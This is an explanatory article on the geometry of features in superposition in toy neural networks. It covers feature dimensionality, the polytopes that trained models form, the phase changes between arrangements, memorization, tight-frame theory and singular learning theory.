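# Feature geometry in superposition: polytopes and phase changes in toy models

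## The toy model and how a feature can take a fraction of a dimension

In superposition, a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard demonstrated this by training small networks to compress many input values into a few hidden numbers and then recover the originals. The stored values settled into regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each value took up a simple fraction of a dimension, such as 1/2 or 2/3, and when the researchers made the inputs sparser, the arrangement changed in jumps. The pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" to the team, who suspected that part of it was peculiar to the toy model.

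The work came out of interpretability research, which tries to explain what the parts of a trained network do. This is harder because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one possible explanation. If features overlapped in a regular geometry in large networks too, that geometry would help researchers separate them.

### Features as directions

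A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a floppy ear. A layer with m neurons holds m numbers, which define a point in m-dimensional space. On the usual view, each feature has its own direction in that space, and the layer's state is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use for words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

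To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the layer's state with that feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the dot product equals the feature's value exactly. If two directions are not perpendicular, the result for one feature also includes part of the other's value, an error called interference.

An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore in principle store many extra features with a little interference from each. A purely linear network gains nothing from this. Encoding n features and reading them back linearly multiplies the input by an n × n matrix. Perfect recovery would require the identity matrix, which has rank n, but the actual matrix has rank at most m because everything passes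 through m numbers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for independent features of equal variance, the squared error is therefore at least n − m times the variance of one feature. Keeping m features and dropping the rest already achieves this minimum, so overlap can match it but not improve on it. When some features matter more than others, the linear network keeps the m most important, much as principal component analysis would. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) describes the limit in the same terms and identifies nonlinearity as what removes it.

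### Why overlap pays when features are rare

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number, h. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). The model stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, so h is the first minus the second. It reads the first back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the readouts are 0 and 1. If neither is present, h and both readouts are 0, which is correct. The scheme fails only when both are present, because their contributions cancel and both features look absent.

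Shi and colleagues work out the price. Let each feature be present with probability p, independently of the other. Both are present with probability p², and the total expected squared error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always answering zero for the other costs p. Sharing therefore wins whenever p is below 1/2, and for rare features it wins easily: at p = 0.05 the two errors are 0.005 and 0.05. (A fairer rival would answer with the average of the missing feature instead of zero. That moves the break-even point down to p = 1/3 and barely changes the comparison at 0.05.)

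The ReLU is essential here. The best linear readout of either feature from h explains half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are, because both features contribute equally to the variance of h. With the ReLU, the explained share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as p shrinks.

Three features fit into two dimensions in the same way, with their directions 120° apart so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. When one feature is active with value t, the raw readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero. When two are active at t, each reads as t/2. When all three are active at t, the directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an all-zero input. The arrangement therefore represents a single active feature perfectly but does worse when more are active, which is tolerable only if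 that rarely happens.

A ReLU removes only negative interference. Interference between two directions less than 90° apart is positive, so it passes through the ReLU unless a negative bias offsets it, and that bias also shrinks the true signal.

The ideas behind this predate 2022. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, had established that one can recover a vector of n entries, only k of them nonzero, from on the order of k log(n/k) linear measurements. Sparse coding, which *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces to Olshausen and Field's work on natural images, is a way to find the directions when they are unknown. The earliest application to neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). In it, Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the vector for a word such as "tie" is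 a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses (the garment, the drawn match), and used sparse coding to recover approximations of those senses from about 2,000 shared components.

### The model in full

The toy model takes an input x with n entries, one per feature, and passes it through m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is an m × n matrix whose i-th column, W_i, is the direction of feature i. The model uses the transpose of W to reconstruct the features, so it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias vector b has one entry per feature. Training adjusts only W and b, so a model that puts five features into two dimensions has fifteen parameters. For comparison, the researchers also trained a linear version, identical except that it lacks the ReLU.

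Written out for a single feature, the output is

x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) use this split in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* to argue that the interference behaves as noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. They add that correlated features can break this assumption, which matters for realistic data.

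If the model leaves a feature out, so that W_i is zero, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, which the bias supplies. For stored features, a negative bias removes small positive interference.

The data are synthetic, since nobody has a list of the true features of a real network. Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The density is 1 − S, and the average value of a feature is (1 − S)/2. In the basic setup, the features are independent and share the same S. At S = 0 every feature is active on every input, while at S = 0.95 each is active on about one input in twenty. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and think an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural. They picture x as the activity of an imagined larger network in which every feature has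 its own neuron, and the toy model as a small network meant to carry the same information.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i, which represents how much a real task depends on that feature. In the experiments that produced the cleanest shapes, every feature had importance 1 and the same sparsity, so the setup didn't favor giving any feature more room than another.

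The toy model stores features and computes nothing from them except their own values. The correct answer is always known, which makes the model easy to check but also rather unlike a language model.

### Measuring a feature's share

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others clearly has one dimension, and a feature with W_i = 0 has none. For everything in between, Elhage and colleagues define the feature dimensionality

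D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. The numerator measures how fully the model represents the feature: about 1 if it stores the feature and 0 if it ignores it. For the denominator, project every feature direction onto the line along which feature i points, square the results and add them up. This measures how many features share that line. The sum includes feature i itself, which contributes ‖W_i‖², so D_i cannot exceed 1.

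Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use the same quantity under the name "capacity". Their formula looks different, but multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ‖W_i‖² produces it. Rotating all the directions together, or stretching them all by the same factor, leaves D_i unchanged. They also interpret it statistically. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, D_i is the squared correlation between a feature and its raw readout, before the bias and the ReLU. This squared correlation is the "exactly half" in the two-feature example, where each feature in the opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2.

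If all the feature directions have length one, a feature's fraction is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of the squared cosines of its angles to the other features. In an antipodal pair, where two features point in exactly opposite directions, the cosine is −1. In a triangle both cosines are −1/2, and in a tetrahedron all three are −1/3. In a pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72°, with cosine 0.309, and two other features at 144°, with cosine −0.809.

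| Shape | Features | Dimensions used | Denominator | D_i | Sum over the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 | 3 × 2/3 = 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 | 4 × 3/4 = 3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2(0.0955) + 2(0.6545) = 5/2 | 2/5 | 5 × 2/5 = 2 |

In every row, each feature's share is the number of dimensions the shape occupies divided by the number of features, so the shares add up to the number of dimensions. The same space can also hold more than one shape. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. The two groups don't interfere with each other, so each feature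 in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, for a total of three.

When features are arranged unevenly, their dimensionalities sum to less than the number of dimensions available. For example, three unit directions in a plane at 0°, 45° and 90° have dimensionalities of 2/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which sum to 11/6 rather than 2. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the sum can never exceed the number of dimensions. The conditions under which it reaches that limit are part of the theory of why the shapes form.

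D_i can be a misleading guide to shape, though. Because it squares the overlaps, it loses their sign. Two features pointing in the same direction get 1/2 each, as do two pointing in opposite directions, but the first two are indistinguishable, while the second two can be recovered whenever only one is active. Different shapes can also give the same fraction. If one feature lies along each of the six axes joining opposite corners of an icosahedron, every squared cosine between two features is 1/5, so each feature gets 1/(1 + 5/5) = 1/2 without any antipodal pairs. Shi and colleagues add that D_i describes only the directions and does not indicate how accurately a decoder recovers the feature. Identifying a shape in a trained model requires looking at the individual dot products in WᵀW, so Elhage and colleagues plotted the fractions together with graphs linking each feature to those it overlaps.

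## Experiments: the shapes that trained toy models form and when they change

In their simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues train a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the network represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and does not represent the other three, as a linear network would. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two antipodal pairs and leaves out the fifth. At 90%, all five form a pentagon. Larger networks behave similarly. With 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before, the less important features begin to share dimensions first, and the most important ones do so only as sparsity rises further.

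Importance and sparsity both affect these results, so it is hard to tell which one causes a given effect. The team ran separate experiments that isolated one or two factors at a time.

### Four hundred identical features

In the main experiment, each network had 30 hidden dimensions in which to represent 400 features. All the features had importance 1 and the same sparsity, which the researchers varied between networks. They estimated how many features a network had stored by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, written ‖W‖²_F. This works because a stored feature has a squared length of about 1 and an ignored one about 0. Dividing the number of hidden dimensions, m, by this sum gives m/‖W‖²_F, the average number of dimensions per stored feature.

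As features become rarer, this average stays near 1 over one range of sparsity and near 1/2 over another, rather than falling steadily. The network stores about 30 features when the average is near 1 and about 60 when it is near 1/2. In the second case it ignores the remaining 340 or so, and the weights show that the 60 come in antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues report that the exact sizes matter little, because adding more features makes no difference once they far outnumber the dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored.

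The feature dimensionalities D_i are more informative than the average because they cluster at specific fractions: 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (antipodal pairs), 2/5 (pentagons), 3/8 (square antiprisms) and 0 (ignored features). A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted 45° relative to the opposite face. Its eight corners share three dimensions, which gives 3/8, the same fraction an ordinary cube would give.

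The average has a plateau at 1, but no cluster is visible there. The researchers' explanation is that when features are dense, nothing distinguishes individual features from mixtures of them, so the network can do equally well by filling its 30 dimensions with arbitrary mixtures.

The plot also has no line at 3/5, the share each feature would get if the five corners of a triangular bipyramid divided its three dimensions equally. A triangular bipyramid is a triangle with one extra point above its centre and another below. The two extra points form an antipodal pair perpendicular to the triangle, as in the "rock, paper, scissors" and "heads, tails" example, so the plot has points at 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair. Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid gives five features 2/5 and two features 1/2, where equal shares would be 3/7. An octahedron consists of three perpendicular antipodal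 pairs, so its six corners get 1/2 each, which is also the equal share.

Elhage and colleagues call such mutually perpendicular groups "tegum factors", or more plainly orthogonal blocks, after the operation that combines them into a larger polytope. Shapes from two- and three-dimensional geometry may appear in a 30-dimensional space because the space divides into many small blocks, with one small shape in each. The blocks also limit how many features can interfere at once. Across 3,200 training runs by Ivanov and colleagues, the feature dimensionalities added up to roughly the number of hidden dimensions, which is consistent with this explanation.

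### Ignored, shared or dedicated

To see what happens when one feature matters more than another, Elhage and colleagues returned to models with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, coloured by what had happened to the second feature.

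The phase diagram for two features and one hidden dimension has three regions. The network represents only the first feature in one region, only the second in another, and both as an antipodal pair in the third. When features are dense, it represents only the more important one. The two share the dimension only when features are sparse, and even then a large enough difference in importance can prevent sharing.

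The boundaries look abrupt, both in the trained networks and in a calculation that compares the losses of the three arrangements. Elhage and colleagues call any discontinuous switch a "phase change", without requiring an infinitely large system, as physicists do. The trained map is blurry where the three regions meet. Averaging nine networks could cause some of the blur, but an exact solution by Tom McGrath of DeepMind indicates that the best arrangement does change gradually there.

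With three features in two dimensions, the researchers varied the importance of the third feature and the density of all three. The third feature can get its own dimension while the first two share the other, which isn't possible with only two features. A feature's share of the space therefore depends on the other features as well as on its own importance and frequency. The trained networks again switched between distinct arrangements.

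### Bending and breaking a pentagon

The next experiment started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each with a density of 0.05, which form a regular pentagon. The researchers then changed the density of one feature and kept the other four at 0.05.

When one of the pentagon's five features became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved toward it. The pentagon deformed continuously until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others (a density of roughly 0.02), at which point the best arrangement changed abruptly. The four common features formed two perpendicular antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector shrank to zero. Each feature's dimensionality had been about 2/5. It became 1/2 for the four common features and 0 for the rare one, so the total remained 2.

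Two antipodal pairs reproduce each of their four features perfectly when it is active alone, but they leave out the fifth. A pentagon represents all five, but positive interference between neighbouring corners causes errors. The network reduces these errors with a negative bias and longer feature directions.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives a length of 1.17 and a bias of −0.28 for the limiting case in which exactly one feature is active at a time. These values imply that a feature active at full strength produces a signal of 0.42 in each neighbour's readout, which the bias reduces to 0.14. The feature's own readout is 1.09 instead of 1, and any feature weaker than about 0.21 reads as zero. Representing the fifth feature introduces these errors into all five, and the benefit of representing it shrinks as it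 becomes rarer.

Networks often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements because gradient descent (the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss) has trouble moving from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of both the stuck and the successful networks, which gave them a separate loss curve for each shape. Each shape varies smoothly with density, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where the curves cross, because one shape's loss falls below the other's.

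### Jumps during training

These switches all appear in comparisons between separately trained networks. Elhage and colleagues also followed a single network with identical features, plotting each feature's dimensionality throughout training. The network ended up with only antipodal pairs. Along the way, some features stayed at one value for a while, then jumped to another and swapped places with other features. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

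This led the researchers to suspect that the smooth loss curves of large networks consist of many small jumps that blend together. One well-chosen run of a toy model is weak evidence for this conjecture. There is stronger evidence for the jumps themselves, which Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced and Chen and colleagues studied in a setting where they could identify each stage exactly.

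Chen and colleagues put six features into two dimensions, with exactly one feature active per input, and trained on 1,000 examples. They started many runs near a square to make transitions easier to catch. The loss dropped suddenly between plateaus, which matched known polygons. On one path, the network went from a square to a pentagon that output nothing for the sixth feature. It then kept the pentagon and learned to output the sixth feature's average value, 1/12, as a constant.

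A hexagon has a lower loss than the improved pentagon (0.048 compared with 0.062), but Chen and colleagues never saw training go from pentagon to hexagon. They did see that switch when they varied the number of examples instead of training time, using Bayesian sampling, which draws many possible sets of weights in proportion to how well they fit the data and a prior assumption about the weights. Hexagons replaced pentagons as the most common result between 600 and 700 examples.

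Elhage and colleagues note that their networks do not store six independent features as a hexagon. The difference probably arises because features never occur together in Chen and colleagues' data, so crowding them adds less to the loss.

### How well the results hold up

Several outside researchers repeated parts of the work before publication, writing their own code from an early draft. Elhage and colleagues invited them to comment and printed their replies with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and McGrath both reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams, and Sachan also reproduced the plot for identical features. Wu and Mossing reproduced the clustering of feature dimensionalities and the jumps "with very little fuss". None of them mentions repeating the pentagon experiment, but the main findings clearly didn't come from a bug, and anyone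 who follows the same method should get much the same shapes.

The original model uses a ReLU as its activation function, the nonlinear step. Sachan reported that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. In the full study, Scherlis and colleagues compared the ReLU with a quadratic function and with GeLU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. They also compared Anthropic's model with one of their own, which computes a weighted sum of the squared features instead of recovering each feature separately.

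In Anthropic's model, a feature's dimensionality stays close to 1/2 over a large part of the diagram, presumably because of antipodal pairs. In the Redwood model, a sparse feature's dimensionality has no such plateau and rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important. Anthropic's networks also form many small orthogonal blocks, while in Redwood's, all the features that share space form one large block with no simple shape. Both models use superposition, so superposition alone doesn't produce triangles and pentagons. Shi and colleagues sensibly conclude that an observed shape has to be interpreted together with the training objective and the data.

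Even in the original model, the shapes are not always regular. In a note added to the paper, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah report that the polytopes are often more regular when more features compete for the same dimensions, especially at high sparsity. Longer training also seems to help. They looked into both effects only briefly.

Some of the results also depend on choosing among runs. For the pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. They found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to train than networks with three. Keeping the lowest-loss run is a reasonable way to find the best arrangement, but it is a weaker guide to what a network trained only once will contain.

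A larger experiment suggests that scale matters too. Guo and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 identical features, with about 50 active at a time, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. Narrow networks stored some of these identical features and almost entirely ignored the rest. As the width increased, the number of stored features grew continuously until every feature was stored. The stored features always outnumbered the dimensions, so superposition occurred at every width.

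Guo and colleagues say the polytopes occur when there are only a few active features and only a few dimensions. At large scale, they treat the overlaps as statistical noise, which predicts the measured loss well. They mainly measured the loss and the lengths of the feature directions, so their results don't rule out small shapes in wide networks. But such shapes aren't needed to explain the results, and the transition they found as width varied was gradual.

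### When the network stores examples instead

The 2022 networks effectively had unlimited data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same model on fixed datasets of different sizes. They used 10,000 features, each active with probability 0.001, so a typical example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length one, which makes memorising easier, and gave the network two hidden dimensions.

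When the number of training examples, T, was small, the feature directions were scattered without order, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. Each example had a dimensionality of 2/T. The network represented whole examples as if they were features. The corners can be much closer together than those of a feature polygon because the network never has to represent two examples at once.

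With many examples, the network instead stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither features nor examples formed a clean shape, and the error on new data rose before it fell as the dataset grew, a pattern known as double descent. To check that the pattern wasn't specific to one dataset, Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random datasets of each size.

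Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found the same three regimes with different boundaries. His networks began to store features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original experiments, and neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. This threshold moved when he changed the feature density, but not when he changed the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The networks began to store features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data, though this rule was less exact for networks with more hidden dimensions.

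A regular polygon can consist of general features, memorised examples or a mix of the two, so its shape alone is not enough to identify features. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four ordinary features, in the place where the fifth would have been.

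## Theory: why regular shapes form and where the jumps come from

The toy model is simple enough that much of its behaviour follows from the loss function. Elhage and colleagues start by sorting the inputs by how many features are active. With n features of sparsity S, the loss is

L = Sⁿ L₀ + Sⁿ⁻¹(1 − S) L₁ + Sⁿ⁻²(1 − S)² L₂ + … + (1 − S)ⁿ Lₙ

where L_k collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases. For the five features at density 0.05 that form a pentagon, 77% of inputs have no active features, 20% have one, and only about 2% have two or more. When features are this rare, L₁ matters most.

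Suppose all features are equally important and the biases are zero. If feature i alone is active, with value x, its own readout is ‖W_i‖²x, and the readout of any other feature j is ReLU(W_i·W_j)x. The average of x² is 1/3, so

L₁ = ⅓ [ Σ_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² ]

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second measures the interference between them. If a fixed number of features have directions of length one and the rest have length zero, the first sum is constant. The problem then reduces to placing points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible.

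The geometry of features in superposition resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons settle on the surface of a sphere when they repel one another. Two electrons settle at opposite poles, three form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube, and the trained networks produced square antiprisms too.

The analogy is loose because electrons repel at any distance, while two features stop interfering once their directions are 90° apart, since the ReLU removes negative interference. As long as only one feature is active at a time, moving them further apart has no benefit.

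An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions with no two less than 90° apart, and only m perpendicular antipodal pairs reach that number. Pairs are therefore the densest arrangement in which a single active feature causes no errors, which probably explains why they dominate over a wide range of sparsity. Pentagons and square antiprisms are more crowded, so some of their corners must interfere. They become worthwhile only when inputs with several active features are rare enough. Triangles and tetrahedra are less crowded than pairs, so any advantage they have must come from L₂ and the later terms.

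Triangles and tetrahedra also have a more direct explanation. A model that represents n features in n − 1 dimensions loses at least one direction of the input space, and it cannot distinguish inputs that differ only along that direction. With a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent, the lost direction is (1, 1, …, 1), in which all the features increase together. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is the best direction to lose when the features are equally important and sparse, because they rarely all occur at once.

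### Where the losses cross

Two features in one hidden dimension are enough to produce a jump. Let their importances be 1 and I ≤ 1, and let both have density p. If the network stores only the first feature and outputs the second's average, the remaining error is the second feature's variance times its importance, or I(p/3 − p²/4).

If the model stores both features as an antipodal pair with no bias, it again makes errors only when both are active, which has probability p². Each readout is then too low by the smaller of the two values. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.3 give readouts of 0.5 and 0. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the pair's expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

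The two costs are equal at

p = 4I / (2 + 5I)

Sharing is better than dropping the second feature only below this density. This threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, when the features are equally important, and 0.16 when the second is one tenth as important as the first.

At the threshold, the two arrangements have the same loss, but the second feature's weight is −1 in one and 0 in the other, so the best weights jump as p crosses the threshold. Physicists call this a first-order transition because the lowest achievable loss is continuous there while its slope changes abruptly, falling from 0.38 to 0.05 when I = 1.

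Guo and colleagues extend the comparison to any number of dimensions and to general distributions of feature strength. Placing one extra feature opposite a stored one reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p and increases it by an amount proportional to p², so when independent features are rare enough, some superposition always gives a lower loss than none.

The calculation above allows only weights of 0, 1 and −1. McGrath's exact solution, published as a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper, has no biases but allows any weights, so it could show the gradual changes behind the blurry part of the phase diagram.

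McGrath also found an arrangement that the original team had overlooked. When the features are dense and both are important, the best solution can store them in the same direction, each with a weight of about 1/√2, so that both readouts give the average of the two values. At equal importance, this blend has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and using a bias to output its average. McGrath's version has no biases, so dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3 and the blend is better. In the full model the two losses are equal, which fits the earlier observation that nothing distinguishes dense features from mixtures of them.

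The switch between the blend and the antipodal pair appears to be abrupt. McGrath's loss surfaces sometimes have two minima, and near a switch, gradient descent may reach the better one only from a small range of starting weights. This would explain why networks get stuck. McGrath suggests that hops between minima could also produce the jumps seen during training.

Scherlis and colleagues explain both abrupt and gradual changes by treating the hidden dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. If each additional fraction of a dimension improves a feature less than the previous one did, the best allocation is the one where a little more would help every sharing feature equally. If each additional fraction helps more than the last, a feature should get a whole dimension or nothing.

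In their quadratic model, the outcome depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. Up to a kurtosis of 3, each feature gets either a full dimension or none, so a slight change in importance can switch it from ignored to fully represented. Above 3, the fraction of a dimension it gets changes continuously with importance. For a feature that takes values uniformly between −a and a when active, a kurtosis of 3 corresponds to a density of 0.6.

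### Why the fractions add up

The crossing losses explain the jumps, but they do not explain why the feature dimensionalities in a trained network add up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues study this with the matrix

F = WWᵀ = Σ_i W_i W_iᵀ

which records how heavily the features cover each direction of the hidden space. Assume that they cover all of it, so that F has an inverse. The leverage score of feature i is then

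ℓ_i = W_iᵀ F⁻¹ W_i

It is close to 1 when few other features cover the same direction, and it falls as more of them do. The leverage scores always add up to exactly m, because their sum is the trace of F⁻¹F, the m × m identity matrix. In the same notation,

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / (W_iᵀ F W_i)

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i. The dimensionalities therefore add up to at most m.

The three unit directions at 0°, 45° and 90° from the earlier example have leverage scores of 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4, which sum to 2. Their dimensionalities are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/3, so only the middle feature reaches the limit set by its leverage score.

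A feature reaches its limit when its vector W_i is an eigenvector of F, so that FW_i = λW_i. If every feature reaches its limit, the features divide into groups by their eigenvalue λ. Different groups are perpendicular, and within each group the sum of W_i W_iᵀ is λ times the identity on the space the group spans. Such a group is called a tight frame, meaning that it covers its space evenly. The polygons and polyhedra found in the toy model are all tight frames.

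Scherlis and colleagues had proved this result in 2022. Ivanov and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to the limit in 3,200 runs, using 1,024 identical features, 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity. The totals fell slightly short at high sparsity, where a few features spread across several groups. The theorem assumes exact equality, so it describes these networks only approximately.

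Reaching the limit also doesn't determine the shape, because one large tight frame reaches it just as well as many small ones. If a tight frame contains n features of equal length in m dimensions, each has a dimensionality of m/n. Sixty features in 30 dimensions could all get 1/2 by forming 30 antipodal pairs, or by spreading evenly through the whole space with no antipodal pairs.

Neither the theorem nor the feature dimensionality depends on the signs of the overlaps. Reversing one corner of a triangle leaves F unchanged, so directions at 0°, 60° and 120° form a tight frame with the same dimensionalities of 2/3. But two of the three overlaps are now positive, and the ReLU cannot remove them. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that geometric limits restrict the possible arrangements but do not predict which one training will produce.

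### Why small blocks win

In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, signs don't matter, and the loss depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and on their dimensionalities. Thirty antipodal pairs therefore have exactly the same loss as one even spread of sixty features, if the lengths are the same. The loss doesn't favour the pairs, which is consistent with the single large block that the trained networks formed.

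The two arrangements differ when the output has a ReLU. Antipodal pairs have only negative overlaps. A large frame has the same total squared overlap but spreads it across many features, and some of those overlaps are positive.

Small blocks also limit how many features interfere at once, which is the advantage Elhage and colleagues suggested. At a density of 0.05, the other member of an antipodal pair is active on 5% of inputs. In a single block of sixty features, at least one of the other 59 is active on 95% of inputs, and usually several are. Most interference in small blocks therefore comes from one feature at a time, which the ReLU handles best. This makes the suggestion plausible but does not prove that small blocks minimise the loss.

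Scherlis and colleagues also point to the lengths of the feature directions. Within one tight frame, a feature with a smaller share must have a shorter direction, but separate blocks can have different scales. This helps the toy model when shapes coexist, because the corners of a pentagon have a smaller share than the members of an antipodal pair (2/5 against 1/2) but work best with longer directions.

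### More data, more corners

Chen and colleagues analyze the case of two hidden dimensions in the most detail. Each of their inputs has exactly one active feature, so only the L₁ term remains, and they can write the loss as an explicit formula. They prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Gradient descent slows down near such points, which is why the loss curves have plateaus.

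With six features, the pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and the hexagon 0.04819. Most of the pentagon's loss, about 0.056, comes from the feature it leaves out. The hexagon stores all six, and its loss comes entirely from imperfect readouts.

The hexagon is also more complex than the pentagon by a measure that Chen and colleagues take from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights give the same result. This measure, the local learning coefficient λ (unrelated to the λ of the tight frames), describes how tightly a solution constrains the weights. In simple cases it is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights changes the loss. The pentagon leaves the sixth feature's two weights and its bias largely free, while the hexagon fixes all three, so the coefficient rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

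For n training examples, the theory scores each polygon by its free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ log n + c

The polygon with the lowest score is the most probable. The constant c comes mainly from the prior assumption that weights are small, which favours the pentagon by 2.75. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only as log n, so the hexagon must become the most probable once n is large enough.

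| Training examples | Hexagon's advantage in loss | Pentagon's advantage in complexity | Pentagon's advantage from the prior | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.22 | 8.99 | 2.75 | Pentagon, by 3.5 |
| 601 | 12.35 | 9.60 | 2.75 | About equal |
| 1,000 | 20.55 | 10.36 | 2.75 | Hexagon, by 7.4 |

The formula predicts a switch at about 601 examples, which agrees well with the range of 600 to 700 that Chen and colleagues found by sampling. This agreement wasn't guaranteed, because the formula holds for large n and the constant is a rough estimate.

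This theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through them. Chen and colleagues conjecture that each jump during training has a Bayesian counterpart, a switch between the same two arrangements as the number of examples grows. In the jumps they observed, loss fell and complexity rose, as the theory predicts. Their analysis suggests a Bayesian counterpart for all but two of these jumps, for which it is inconclusive. Not every Bayesian switch has an observed counterpart in training, since they never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon.

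The conjecture is still open. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) says the general connection "remains to be understood", and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls it conjectural. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent.

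### Wide networks and gradual change

Counting corners becomes hopeless when many features are active at once. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, with 10,000 features and about 50 active per input, L₁ contributes practically nothing. Their statistical theory assumes that the network stores r features in directions of equal length and ignores the rest. The average squared cosine between two stored features is then taken to be

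(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

which is the smallest value possible. For r much larger than m this is close to 1/m, the value for random directions. The interference on any one feature is a sum of many small contributions, so Guo and colleagues treat it as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution.

Storing another feature removes the error of ignoring it but adds noise to the others. In the theory, the best number of stored features, r, minimises the total of these two errors, and it closely matches the number the trained networks stored. As the network gets wider, the noise falls and the best r rises steadily until it reaches n, the total number of features. The width at which every feature gets a direction grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. Beyond that width, the loss falls approximately in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width.

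When some features are more frequent than others, the network stores the most frequent ones first and gives them more room. The rarest features come last, so storing every feature takes a wider network.

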